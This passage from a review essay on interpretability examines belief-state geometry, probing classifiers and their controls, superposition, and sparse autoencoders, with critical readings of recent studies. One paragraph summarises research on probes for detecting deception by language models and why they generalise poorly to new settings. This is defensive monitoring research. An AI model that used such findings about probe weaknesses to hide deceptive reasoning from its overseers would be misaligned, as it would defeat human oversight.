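| Student trained on unsteered text | Low | Above chance |
| Optimal observer | – | 0.762 |

The main student did well compared with the 0.125 accuracy expected from guessing, but the second control did nearly as well without any exposure to the ring. Each token carries a little evidence about the active direction, so a model can identify the state by combining evidence from enough tokens, even if it hasn't learned how states follow one another. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 in R² to what the student learned about the ring. In support of this, the difference vanished before the first switch in each document, where information about the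 ring is of no use. The student has probably learned something about the hidden dynamics, but most of what the regression decodes doesn't depend on it.

Jerpelea also asked how the eight states themselves are arranged. Belief geometry is the arrangement of probability distributions, such as the points in the Mess3 triangle. Concept geometry is the arrangement of the values the hidden variable can take. For example, language models place the days of the week on a circle, which reflects how the days are related rather than uncertainty about what day it is.

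For each state, Jerpelea averaged the student's activations over all the tokens that the teacher wrote in that state. The eight averages formed a ring in the right order. This could have been an artefact, because just after a switch the activations may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour on the ring. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only the tokens before the first switch. The ring was no longer the dominant pattern, but a circle in the right order still accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages. The true order fitted best out of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, whereas its fit was unremarkable for both control students.

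Jerpelea concludes that how a hidden variable changes over time can shape the geometry of a concept. A simpler explanation is that the concept geometry in this experiment could be a by-product of the belief geometry. Restricting the analysis to the first stretch doesn't rule this out, because a reader can't be sure that no switch has happened yet. A reader who knows the ring and thinks the state is probably 3 will give most of the remaining probability to 2 and 4, so the average activation for state 3 will lean towards its neighbours. A reader who expects jumps to any state will spread the remaining probability evenly, and no ring will appear.

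### What the beliefs are about

Belief states have much of what Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya wanted from a representation of latent structure. Each hidden state comes with expectations that hold if the process is in that state. The belief goes beyond the tokens that prompted it, and later tokens can overturn it. The main difference is in the vehicle. The salt circuit has one unit for salt, whereas these beliefs occupy planes, curved surfaces or several layers at once. A single unit would usually be at most a small part of whatever represents the hidden state.

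*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the salt example. The sequences consist of groups of three tokens, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. Each token can be positive or negative. In one version, each effect matches the cause with probability 0.8. A positive effect then raises the probability of a positive cause from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second positive effect raises it to 0.94. If the second effect is negative instead, the probability returns to 0.5.

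The networks learned three such systems, each with its own tokens. For one system, they were never trained to predict the cause after both effects. They still predicted it far better than chance, though with about ten times their usual error. Mohammadpour and Franke found that attention combines the effects into a coordinate that tracks the evidence about the cause, and that interventions on the networks' internal states changed their predictions as Bayes' rule requires. So a network can use an inferred cause in the same way with tokens it has never had to combine like this. However, the cause is only partly hidden, since it has its own token, which the networks often saw.

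None of this determines what the beliefs are about. Suppose we replace the state "zero next" in the Zero-One-Random process with two states that behave identically, and let a coin flip decide which one the process enters. The new process has four hidden states but emits the same sequences with the same probabilities, so a network trained on them couldn't track which of the two states the process was in. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate any given process, and they expect networks to track beliefs about the smallest one.

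The smallest generator need not correspond to anything real. Riechers and colleagues trained networks on sequences that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce, but that have a compact description using a single quantum bit. The networks' activations matched the geometry of beliefs about the quantum bit. But the training data were ordinary strings of tokens, so it would be strange to conclude that the networks represented a quantum bit. A more cautious description is that the activations encode what past tokens imply about future ones. The hidden state is then a convenient way for researchers to summarise those implications, and the network may not represent the state itself.

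A defender of latent structures could answer that salt is different, because a real substance causes everything from the taste to the thirst. That reply relies on the same causal connection that the salt circuit needed. In these experiments the connection is weak, because the hidden state is a variable in a researcher's program and the network gets only one kind of evidence about it.

Like Bayes' rule in the salt example, the update rule can only compare the candidates it already has. An observer of the Zero-One-Random process who has seen two 1s in a row is certain that a 0 comes next. If a fault in the process produced a third 1, every route would have probability zero, and the rule would divide zero by zero. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's error units are meant to signal such surprises. A good fit to the correct belief states is no evidence that a network can signal them too.

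### Searching without a chosen variable

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the variable that the regression predicts. A network may encode many other variables equally well, so success with one doesn't show that the network's own computation is organised around it, a limitation of probes in general. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to avoid choosing a variable. The method groups the directions of a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-9B and looks for groups whose joint activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners.

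Such a shape alone is weak evidence, because separate detectors for three kinds of text would also produce three corners. If the points between the corners represent mixed beliefs, a point's position in the shape should predict the next token better than any single direction in the group does. Of 13 promising groups, five passed this test on points near the corners or in the interior, and none of three random groups did. Levinson also tried to steer the model's text towards each corner. Only one of the five groups had a good steering score, and random groups scored as well as most of the real ones. That group's corners seemed to correspond to the third, first and second person, but another language model couldn't reliably recognise text from the second-person corner. Grammatical person is also often obvious from the words, so even a clear result would have been a modest example of a hidden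 variable.

Another option is to use the model's own answers as the target. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, gave a language model stories and asked it after each sentence to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes predicted these ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story without the question, and steering the activations changed the ratings. The model therefore tracks something like the mood of a story before anyone asks about it. But without a known process behind the text, there is no correct belief to compare the ratings with. A rating of 5 could mean that the story is moderately happy, or that the model is uncertain whether it is happy at all.

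## What probes can and cannot show

The regressions that recover belief states from a transformer's activations are probes. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, without changing the network. Researchers have used probes to look for grammar, truth, deception and plans. A successful probe shows that the property can be extracted from the activations, but this is not enough to show that the network represents it.

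### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. The researcher runs the model on sentences in which each word has a label, and saves the activation vector h at every word. A linear probe turns each vector into a probability for each label:

g(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

The softmax function converts any list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy, which is −log₂ p for a word whose correct label received probability p. The penalty is 0.15 bits if p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits if p is 0.1. The researcher then tests the probe on words it was not trained on. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls a probe successful if its average penalty on the test words is below a chosen threshold.

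The penalty also limits how little information the activations can carry:

information about the label ≥ uncertainty about the label without h − average penalty

If nouns and verbs are equally common, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a word is a noun or a verb. A probe with an average penalty of 0.3 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the distinction. A probe that performs badly shows very little, because a better one might have succeeded. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on using probes to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark, describes a negative result as weak evidence that a property is absent.

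### Random labels

A probe's success can also be weaker evidence than it seems. As with the regressions for belief states, a powerful enough probe can itself compute the property from any vector that preserves the input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information even from random features.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict 45 grammatical tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might get the tag for adverbs and "cat" the tag for past-tense verbs. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.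 The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large MLP does nearly as well on tags with no pattern, so it may have learned the real tags word by word too. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore poor evidence that ELMo's activations are organised by grammar.

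But selectivity also depends on the activations. Linear probes were less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps the probe memorise labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model instead of a trained one. Low selectivity can mean that the probe is too powerful or that the activations make individual words easy to recognise.

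A probe can also choose the right answer often and still have a high average penalty, if it is very confident when it is wrong. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed five versions of a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. At one position in the text, the selectivity for the answer letter was above 25 percentage points in all five versions. In three of them, however, the average penalty was larger than the uncertainty about the letter, so the formula did not guarantee any information about it.

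### Confounded properties

Random labels can't reveal a confound, so Barez and colleagues go too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property in question. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict people's ages from the face network's activations. The probe would do much worse on randomly assigned ages, so its selectivity would be high, but it might still be detecting wrinkles. *Excess Separability* therefore calls for a second control, the best classifier one can build from the surface differences between the two sets of examples. For the faces, this would mean checking how well wrinkles alone predict age.

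Testing the probe on a different kind of data can also expose a confound. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes to estimate how well writers knew the language they were writing in. Performance fell by 37.9% when the test texts came from a different collection. The probes seemed to have relied on each text's language and topic, which were both related to the proficiency scores in the training data.

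A probe's failure outside the setting it was trained in doesn't show that the network lacks the property the probe was meant to detect. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) studied probes for detecting deception by language models, which are sometimes unreliable in new settings. When a search restricted the probe to 8 to 15 directions in the activations, training it in the original setting worked nearly as well as training it in the new one. The activations contained a signal that generalised, but ordinary training hadn't isolated it. The search needed labelled examples from the new setting, so it doesn't help when there are none.

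Williams and colleagues recount a similar history of probes for truth. In 2023, two groups showed they could decode from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and one of them described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes generalised poorly. They also argued that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it to produce suitable behaviour. Marks and Tegmark responded in 2024 with new datasets and with experiments that changed the activations to see whether the outputs changed too.

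### Harding's three criteria

Harding turns several philosophical demands on representation into tests that researchers can carry out with probes. A network's activations represent a property if they meet three criteria:

- information: the activations carry information about the property
- use: the network uses this information to perform its task
- misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a particular input

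A successful probe is enough to meet the first criterion. The other two require interventions. Harding illustrates these with BERT, an early transformer, further trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it processed "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes well".

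The researcher first trains a probe to distinguish nouns from verbs using the activations of a middle layer. For "waltzes" in this sentence, the probe might give "noun" a probability of only 10%. That fits the researcher's suspicion, but BERT may have rejected the sentence for some other reason. So the researcher changes the activation vector until the probe's output reaches a chosen value, and runs the remaining layers on the changed vector. The percentages below are illustrative.

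| Intervention | Sentence | Probability of "noun" | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate | "Mary ate apples in the garden", which BERT accepts | "apples": 95% → 50% | BERT becomes less sure that the sentence is grammatical |
| Modify | The same sentence | "apples": 95% → 5% | BERT rejects the sentence, as if "apples" were a verb |
| Correct | "John danced waltzes across the room" | "waltzes": 10% → nearly 100% | BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence |

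Ablating removes information by making the probe less certain. It tests whether BERT uses that information, and it works best on sentences that BERT judges correctly. It might improve BERT's judgment of the waltzes sentence, because it would remove a false certainty. Modifying moves the probe's output to any distribution the researcher chooses, and correcting moves it to the true one. If the correction makes BERT accept the waltzes sentence, the original vector misrepresented "waltzes".

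Each intervention must leave the probes for other properties roughly where they were. Otherwise BERT's verdict might change because the researcher had accidentally altered what the vector encodes about "danced". Harding suggests moving the vector in small steps that reduce

CE(true label, g(h)) + Σ λ_Y CE(g_Y(h₀), g_Y(h))

Here CE is the cross-entropy, h₀ is the original vector, and each g_Y is a probe for another property Y. The first term moves the probe's output towards "noun". The remaining terms penalise any effect on the other probes' outputs, and each λ_Y sets the weight of its penalty.

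The output must also change in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model uses information about number (singular or plural), ablating that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model instead switched to "was" and "were", its performance might get worse, but that wouldn't be evidence that it had been using the information.

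### Deleting one direction is not enough

Harding requires an intervention to work on every probe that could plausibly stand in for the way the rest of the network reads the vector. In practice, researchers often train one linear probe, delete its direction from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this is unreliable. Suppose a network stores the same yes-or-no answer y in two places:

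h = (y, y)

A hidden state h = (y, y) contains two copies of the answer y, and a probe might read only the first. If the researcher deletes that copy, h becomes (0, y), and a new probe can read the answer from the second. Performance then collapses if the later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs the answer, because h still contains it.

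Jiang trained several kinds of network on simple tasks, deleted a probe's direction, and trained a new probe on what was left. In every case Jiang checked, the new probe was about as accurate as the old one.

The remedy is to keep training probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe does better than chance. Jiang applied this to parity, where the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs at each point whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the pretrained model Mamba-130M, deleting a single direction had removed only 0.02% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting 256 directions removed 89%, compared with about 1% for 256 random directions, which showed that the network depended heavily on information it had seemed not to use.

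The comparison with random directions shows that the damage wasn't due only to the number of directions deleted. It doesn't show that only parity was affected, and Harding had already objected that this method can destroy information about other properties too. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can read. In one small network, a new probe performed at chance after the deletions, yet the network solved the task as well as before. These networks have to output parity, so it isn't very surprising that they depend on it. The main lesson is that a small effect from deleting one direction is not evidence that a network doesn't use the property.

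Jiang also tested probes in Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer trained to track how deeply brackets were nested. The probes were most accurate at the last layer, but deleting a probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier. The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore be the wrong place to look for the vehicle of a representation.

### Whose mistake is it?

In the waltzes example, the researcher knows that "waltzes" is a noun and that the sentence is grammatical. BERT has no access to either fact and never detects its mistake. Harding acknowledges that this notion of representation is "task-relative", meaning that the researcher specifies the task and a measure of how good each output is.

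This makes misrepresentation depend on the choice of task. Suppose the task were instead to predict which sentences hurried readers reject, and that they do reject this one. BERT's output would then be right, and correcting the vector would make it worse. By Harding's definition, the same vector in the same network would no longer misrepresent "waltzes".

A defender of teleosemantics can reply that training on grammaticality labels gave BERT its task, so the task is not an arbitrary choice. Harding wants the criteria to be compatible with such theories. But for Bickhard, and for Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, the standard of correctness would still lie outside the system. Harding's tests can show that a wrong internal state caused a wrong output, which is useful for repairing the network, but they don't show that the state was wrong for the network itself.

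The tests also do not always determine what the state is about. If two properties always go together in the data, a researcher may be unable to change the information about one without changing the information about the other. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which of them the activations represent. This could be true of age and wrinkles in a network trained only on photographs in which older people have more wrinkles.

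### A test for conditional patterns

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya require more of a state than a single decodable property. On their account, an experiment has to show that the same state supports several predictions, each under its own condition, as "salt" does for taste and thirst. It also has to show that one failed prediction undermines the others.

One could test this with two invented powders. A transformer learns to predict short records of what happened to the powder in a jar. Powder A tastes salty, melts ice and burns with a yellow flame. Powder B tastes sweet, leaves ice alone and burns with a green flame. The jars contain A and B equally often. Each record begins with the powder's colour, which is grey for 90% of jars of A and 10% of jars of B, and white for the rest. If a record begins "grey taste", a well-trained network should therefore give "salty" a probability of 90%.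 It should give the same probability to "melts" after "grey ice" and to "yellow" after "grey flame".

Probing alone can't show that one state supports all three predictions. Every jar that tastes salty also melts ice, so a probe for one is automatically a probe for the other. The network might still keep two copies of the information, as in Jiang's example, and use one for taste and the other for ice. The experiment therefore needs interventions:

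1. Find the smallest change to the activations at "grey" that makes the network predict "sweet" after "taste". Keep the change and replace "taste" with "ice" or "flame". If one state supports all the predictions, these should switch to powder B's results too.
2. Check the conditions. Some records should mention unrelated events, such as somebody tasting soup. The change should have no effect on how the soup tastes.
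3. Let an expectation fail. After "grey, taste, sweet", the probability that the powder melts ice should fall from 90% to nearly zero, although nobody has put it on ice.
4. Undo the revision. At the positions after "sweet", set the part of the activations identified in the first step back to its value for powder A. If the network gave up its expectations by changing this state, it should again predict that the ice will melt.

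The researchers could also exclude any training record that contains both an ice test and a flame test. The network would then have to infer what one test's result implies about the other's, for instance by identifying the powder in the jar.

A network could predict every record perfectly and still fail the first step, because it might have learned a separate rule for each test. On the conditional account, such a network would have no single state that represents the powder. But failing the first step would be weaker evidence than passing it, because the smallest change might affect only how the network turns a shared state into a prediction about taste.

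The network comes closer to detecting its mistake in the third step than BERT did. The record contradicts the network's prediction, and the network changes its other predictions in response, without a researcher supplying the correct label or judging the output. As with belief states, though, the experiment couldn't show that the state is about powders and not just about the usual contents of such records.

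### Similarity between models

All these tests require a researcher to choose a property first. Comparing two networks avoids that choice. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) uses such comparisons as evidence that networks' representations are converging, which it attributes to a shared reality.

Researchers measure the similarity between vision and language models in two main ways, using images with matching captions. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of examples. Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure. For each image, it finds the ten closest images according to the vision model and the ten captions closest to the image's own caption according to the language model, then counts how many of those images and captions belong together.

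Like the accuracy of a probe, these scores need a baseline. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trace the accidental similarity between larger models to two causes. First, in a finite sample, even unrelated sets of activations have a positive CKA, roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples, so wider models look more alike. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score.

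To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. This gave a threshold τ that chance alone rarely exceeds. With s for the original score and a maximum score of 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

If two pairs of models each score 0.4, but τ is 0.1 for the small pair and 0.3 for the large pair, their corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.14.

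Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85, since their chance level is only about 1% with ten neighbours among 1,024 examples and doesn't depend on a model's width. They conclude that models converge on which examples are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

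Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with far more examples. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours when there were 1,024 examples, but only 0.8% when there were 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car. With more cars available, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Agreement remained stable when the researchers increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection. The models therefore seem to share broad categories but not the finer distinctions within them.

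Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the global version of the hypothesis is still an open question. They argue that correcting a best-match score taken over many layers can itself remove a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85), and they could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle of the language models or at the end, the corrected scores still changed with model size in the same direction as before.

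Even a perfect score, however, would show little about what single units represent, because rotating the activation space changes neither measure. A face network with separate units for age and smiling would score the same on both measures as one whose units each mixed the two.

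## Features as neurons, directions and curved surfaces

Researchers looking for the vehicle of a representation usually start with single units, because units are the parts that designers build into a network. But ordinary training does not require each unit to stand for one thing, so researchers have also looked for vehicles in directions and curved paths through activation space.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

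Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues recount in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) that the "grandmother cell", a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother, began as a joke. Even the cell famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the sitcom *Friends*.

Some units in artificial networks respond to many unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls these units polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Units that match a single feature also exist, but they seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues gave the leading explanation of polysemantic units.

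It isn't always obvious whether two features are unrelated. The Aniston cell, for example, might represent the cast of *Friends*, which would be a single content. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a clear case of polysemanticity, in which a unit combines features that vary independently and don't interact in the process that generates the data. Two actors who share scenes don't meet this condition, but city names and programming-language tokens come closer to meeting it.

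Units can be polysemantic because the network's axes lie at an angle to its features, as with the variables u₁ and u₂, which each mixed age with smiling. Rotating the axes would then give each feature its own unit. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that units can also be polysemantic because the network has more features to encode than it has dimensions, in which case no rotation can give every feature its own unit.

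### Three features in two dimensions

Their explanation, superposition, is that a network can store the extra features by giving them directions that partly overlap. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with a layer of two units that has to encode red, green and blue. The three directions point 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0)

green = (−1/2, √3/2)

blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

To read how much red is present, a later layer can multiply the activation vector by red's direction, number by number, and add up the results. Any two of these directions give −1/2 when multiplied in this way, so a reading of one colour always picks up minus half of the others:

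| Active features | Activation vector | Reading for red | Reading for green | Reading for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Red and green | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes the false readings in the top row. When two colours are active, the readings still identify both, but at half strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel out, so white looks the same as black. Unequal mixtures can also share a vector. A dark red with one third of full red has the same vector as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds of full green and blue. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

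The first unit's activation is red − green/2 − blue/2, and the second's is proportional to green − blue. Both units respond to more than one colour, which is unavoidable with three colours and two units.

The overlaps can be much smaller in larger spaces. Among n directions of equal length in d dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))]

or more. This is 1/2 for three directions in two dimensions, but only about 0.03 for 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. The small overlaps add up when many features are active, so Ivanitskiy and colleagues worked out how many a network can handle if each feature is simply on or off. With well-spread directions, it can identify every combination of up to roughly √d active features. If it only has to succeed on nearly all combinations, the limit rises to roughly d / log n.

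### Activations as sums of directions

Superposition assumes that features are directions in the first place. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In the terms of *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, an activation vector h is a weighted sum of feature vectors:

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the direction that encodes feature i, and fᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present.

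In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The sum of an image network's activations for the separate pictures was close to its activations for the combined picture. Across ten such examples, sums of activations matched better than a baseline, but sums of pixels did not. The test is small, and a network that merely averaged over the regions of a picture might also do well on it.

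Klindt and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect sums. They treat features as latent variables that generate the data, and prove that a network trained to classify the data recovers those variables up to a linear transformation. The proof assumes that every latent variable matters for the task and that the network preserves all of them. A linear transformation can still mix the variables, as it did with age and smile, so they propose using sparsity to separate them.

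### How researchers find directions and label them

Sparse autoencoders use sparsity to choose the directions into which they split an activation vector. In the usual version, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an encoder computes the activations z of the latents, and a decoder turns them into a reconstruction ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

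ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second, weighted by λ, penalises latent activity, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each vector from few latents. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

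That is too many to label by hand, so researchers usually use another language model to do it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe the standard procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The labelling model receives passages that activate a latent most strongly and generates a short explanation. To score the explanation, a model receives it with passages in which some tokens are marked, and classifies whether the marks show where the latent was active.

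Labelling a latent from the passages that activate it treats content as indication. The label names whatever tends to be present when the latent is active, so the procedure inherits the disjunction problem. It also provides little information about cases in which the feature is present but the latent is inactive. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms". The latent's activation distinguished English sentences containing the phrase from those without it 99% of the time, but accuracy fell to 64% on French translations. Guessing would give 50%. The latent was not active on the French phrase for "living room". The label fits the passages that produced it, but "the English phrase 'living room'" would have been more accurate.

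Labels can also misdescribe the passages themselves. Another latent distinguished Italian places from others almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Are all features directions?

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis in the 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak version is that some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions, and the strong version is that all or nearly all of them do. Smith considers the weak version well supported but points out that finding more directions, however many, is not much evidence for the strong one.

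Researchers who hold the strong version often also assume that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. Together, the two claims imply that a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe the whole network. Smith objects to this picture for several reasons.

An autoencoder can find more features without describing the network better. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. An autoencoder with nine latents might learn one for each combination, which would hide the fact that colour and shape are separate. Smith compares this to Funes, a Borges character who gives every number its own name and can't see why that defeats the purpose of a number system.

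A direction can also have a clear function without corresponding to anything in the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have one too. A list of the passages that activate the counter would baffle anyone who didn't know the procedure it served. The counter could still be a direction, so this objection applies only to the labels.

The objection to the strong version itself is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a deep search led to better positions. The preference depends on the whole search, and perhaps no part of the program encodes the reasons for it. Smith doubts that language models contain a literal search of this kind, so the example shows only what is possible. Even so, failing to find a direction for some piece of knowledge is not evidence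 that the system lacks it.

Smith later wrote that the essay should have said the strong hypothesis *is* wrong, because it leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. The regress seems to defeat only the claim that features explain understanding. A direction could still be the vehicle if its content came from how the rest of the network uses it. Bickhard's anticipations similarly end in internal states that represent nothing by themselves.

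### Do sparse autoencoders find the right directions?

Researchers can check directly whether an autoencoder finds the right features if they make up the features themselves. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder they tested accounted for about two thirds of the variation but recovered almost none of the true directions, and one of the three found only 3. The fourth type, which allows only a fixed number of active latents, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems to be true in language models, the fourth type recovered 43% and the rest 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong directions.

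A similar benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), compared autoencoders with probes trained on labelled examples. The probes scored 0.97 and the best autoencoder about 0.88, on a measure that has a maximum of 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. This comparison favours the probes, because the labels identified the features they had to detect.

Kantamneni and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving both methods labelled data. They trained probes to answer 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, using either the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B or a handful of autoencoder latents. They expected the latents to help when examples were scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled. On average, adding latents to a researcher's options didn't improve the results under any of these conditions, and the latents often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. If the model stored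 its concepts as latents, one would expect them to help at least when data are scarce, although Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even the true units might give only a mild advantage.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. For many models, especially the larger ones, automatic labels for the latents scored about as well as those for trained transformers. The latents in random networks were mostly active on one token or a few, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a latent can accurately indicate the word "Tuesday" even though the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. If an accurate label were enough to establish content, random networks would have nearly as much content as trained ones.

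Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. One baseline froze the latents' directions at random values, and another froze the encoder's weights at random values. A third let the directions move up to 37 degrees from a random start. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the baselines scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

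Even with the limit of 37 degrees, this baseline might have learned something about the model's features. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions rarely have an overlap above 0.06, but a direction that starts at right angles to a true feature vector could move to an overlap of 0.6 with it. Still, the scores don't show that the trained directions are the right ones, which is what researchers had used them to show.

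The evidence on steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its behaviour, is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one study in which suppressing latents removed knowledge about bioweapons less effectively than simpler methods, and another in which suppressing latents was the better way to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled examples were scarce. In Smith's later view, autoencoders are useful for exploring a network but not for finding its true variables.

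### When the vehicle is a curve

Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which suggests that a day's position relative to the others matters as well as its direction. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses this arrangement. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve to the model's output probabilities, which are highest for the right day, with most of the remainder on its neighbours. Both curves are loops with the days in order.

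Steering usually adds a fixed vector to the activations, which moves them in a straight line. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the centre, far from every day. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama along such lines, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated token became likelier than any day. When they moved the activations along the curve through the days, the answer shifted from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. For days, months, letters and ages, following the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to the model's normal ones, on average, than following the straight line did.

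They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs. The activations for days followed the curve better than a straight line did (R² 0.77 against 0.42). Those for ages followed it less closely, but still better than the line (0.47 against 0.24). The search covered only 32 dimensions, all from the space in which they had fitted the curve, so it couldn't have found a path outside that space.

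Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the two curves are almost perfectly correlated, with r = 0.999 for letters and ages. This is weaker evidence than the steering results, because they fitted both curves through the values in their known order, and the distance between two points on such a curve depends largely on how many values lie between them. Even two unrelated sets of points would give a high correlation if joined in the same order.

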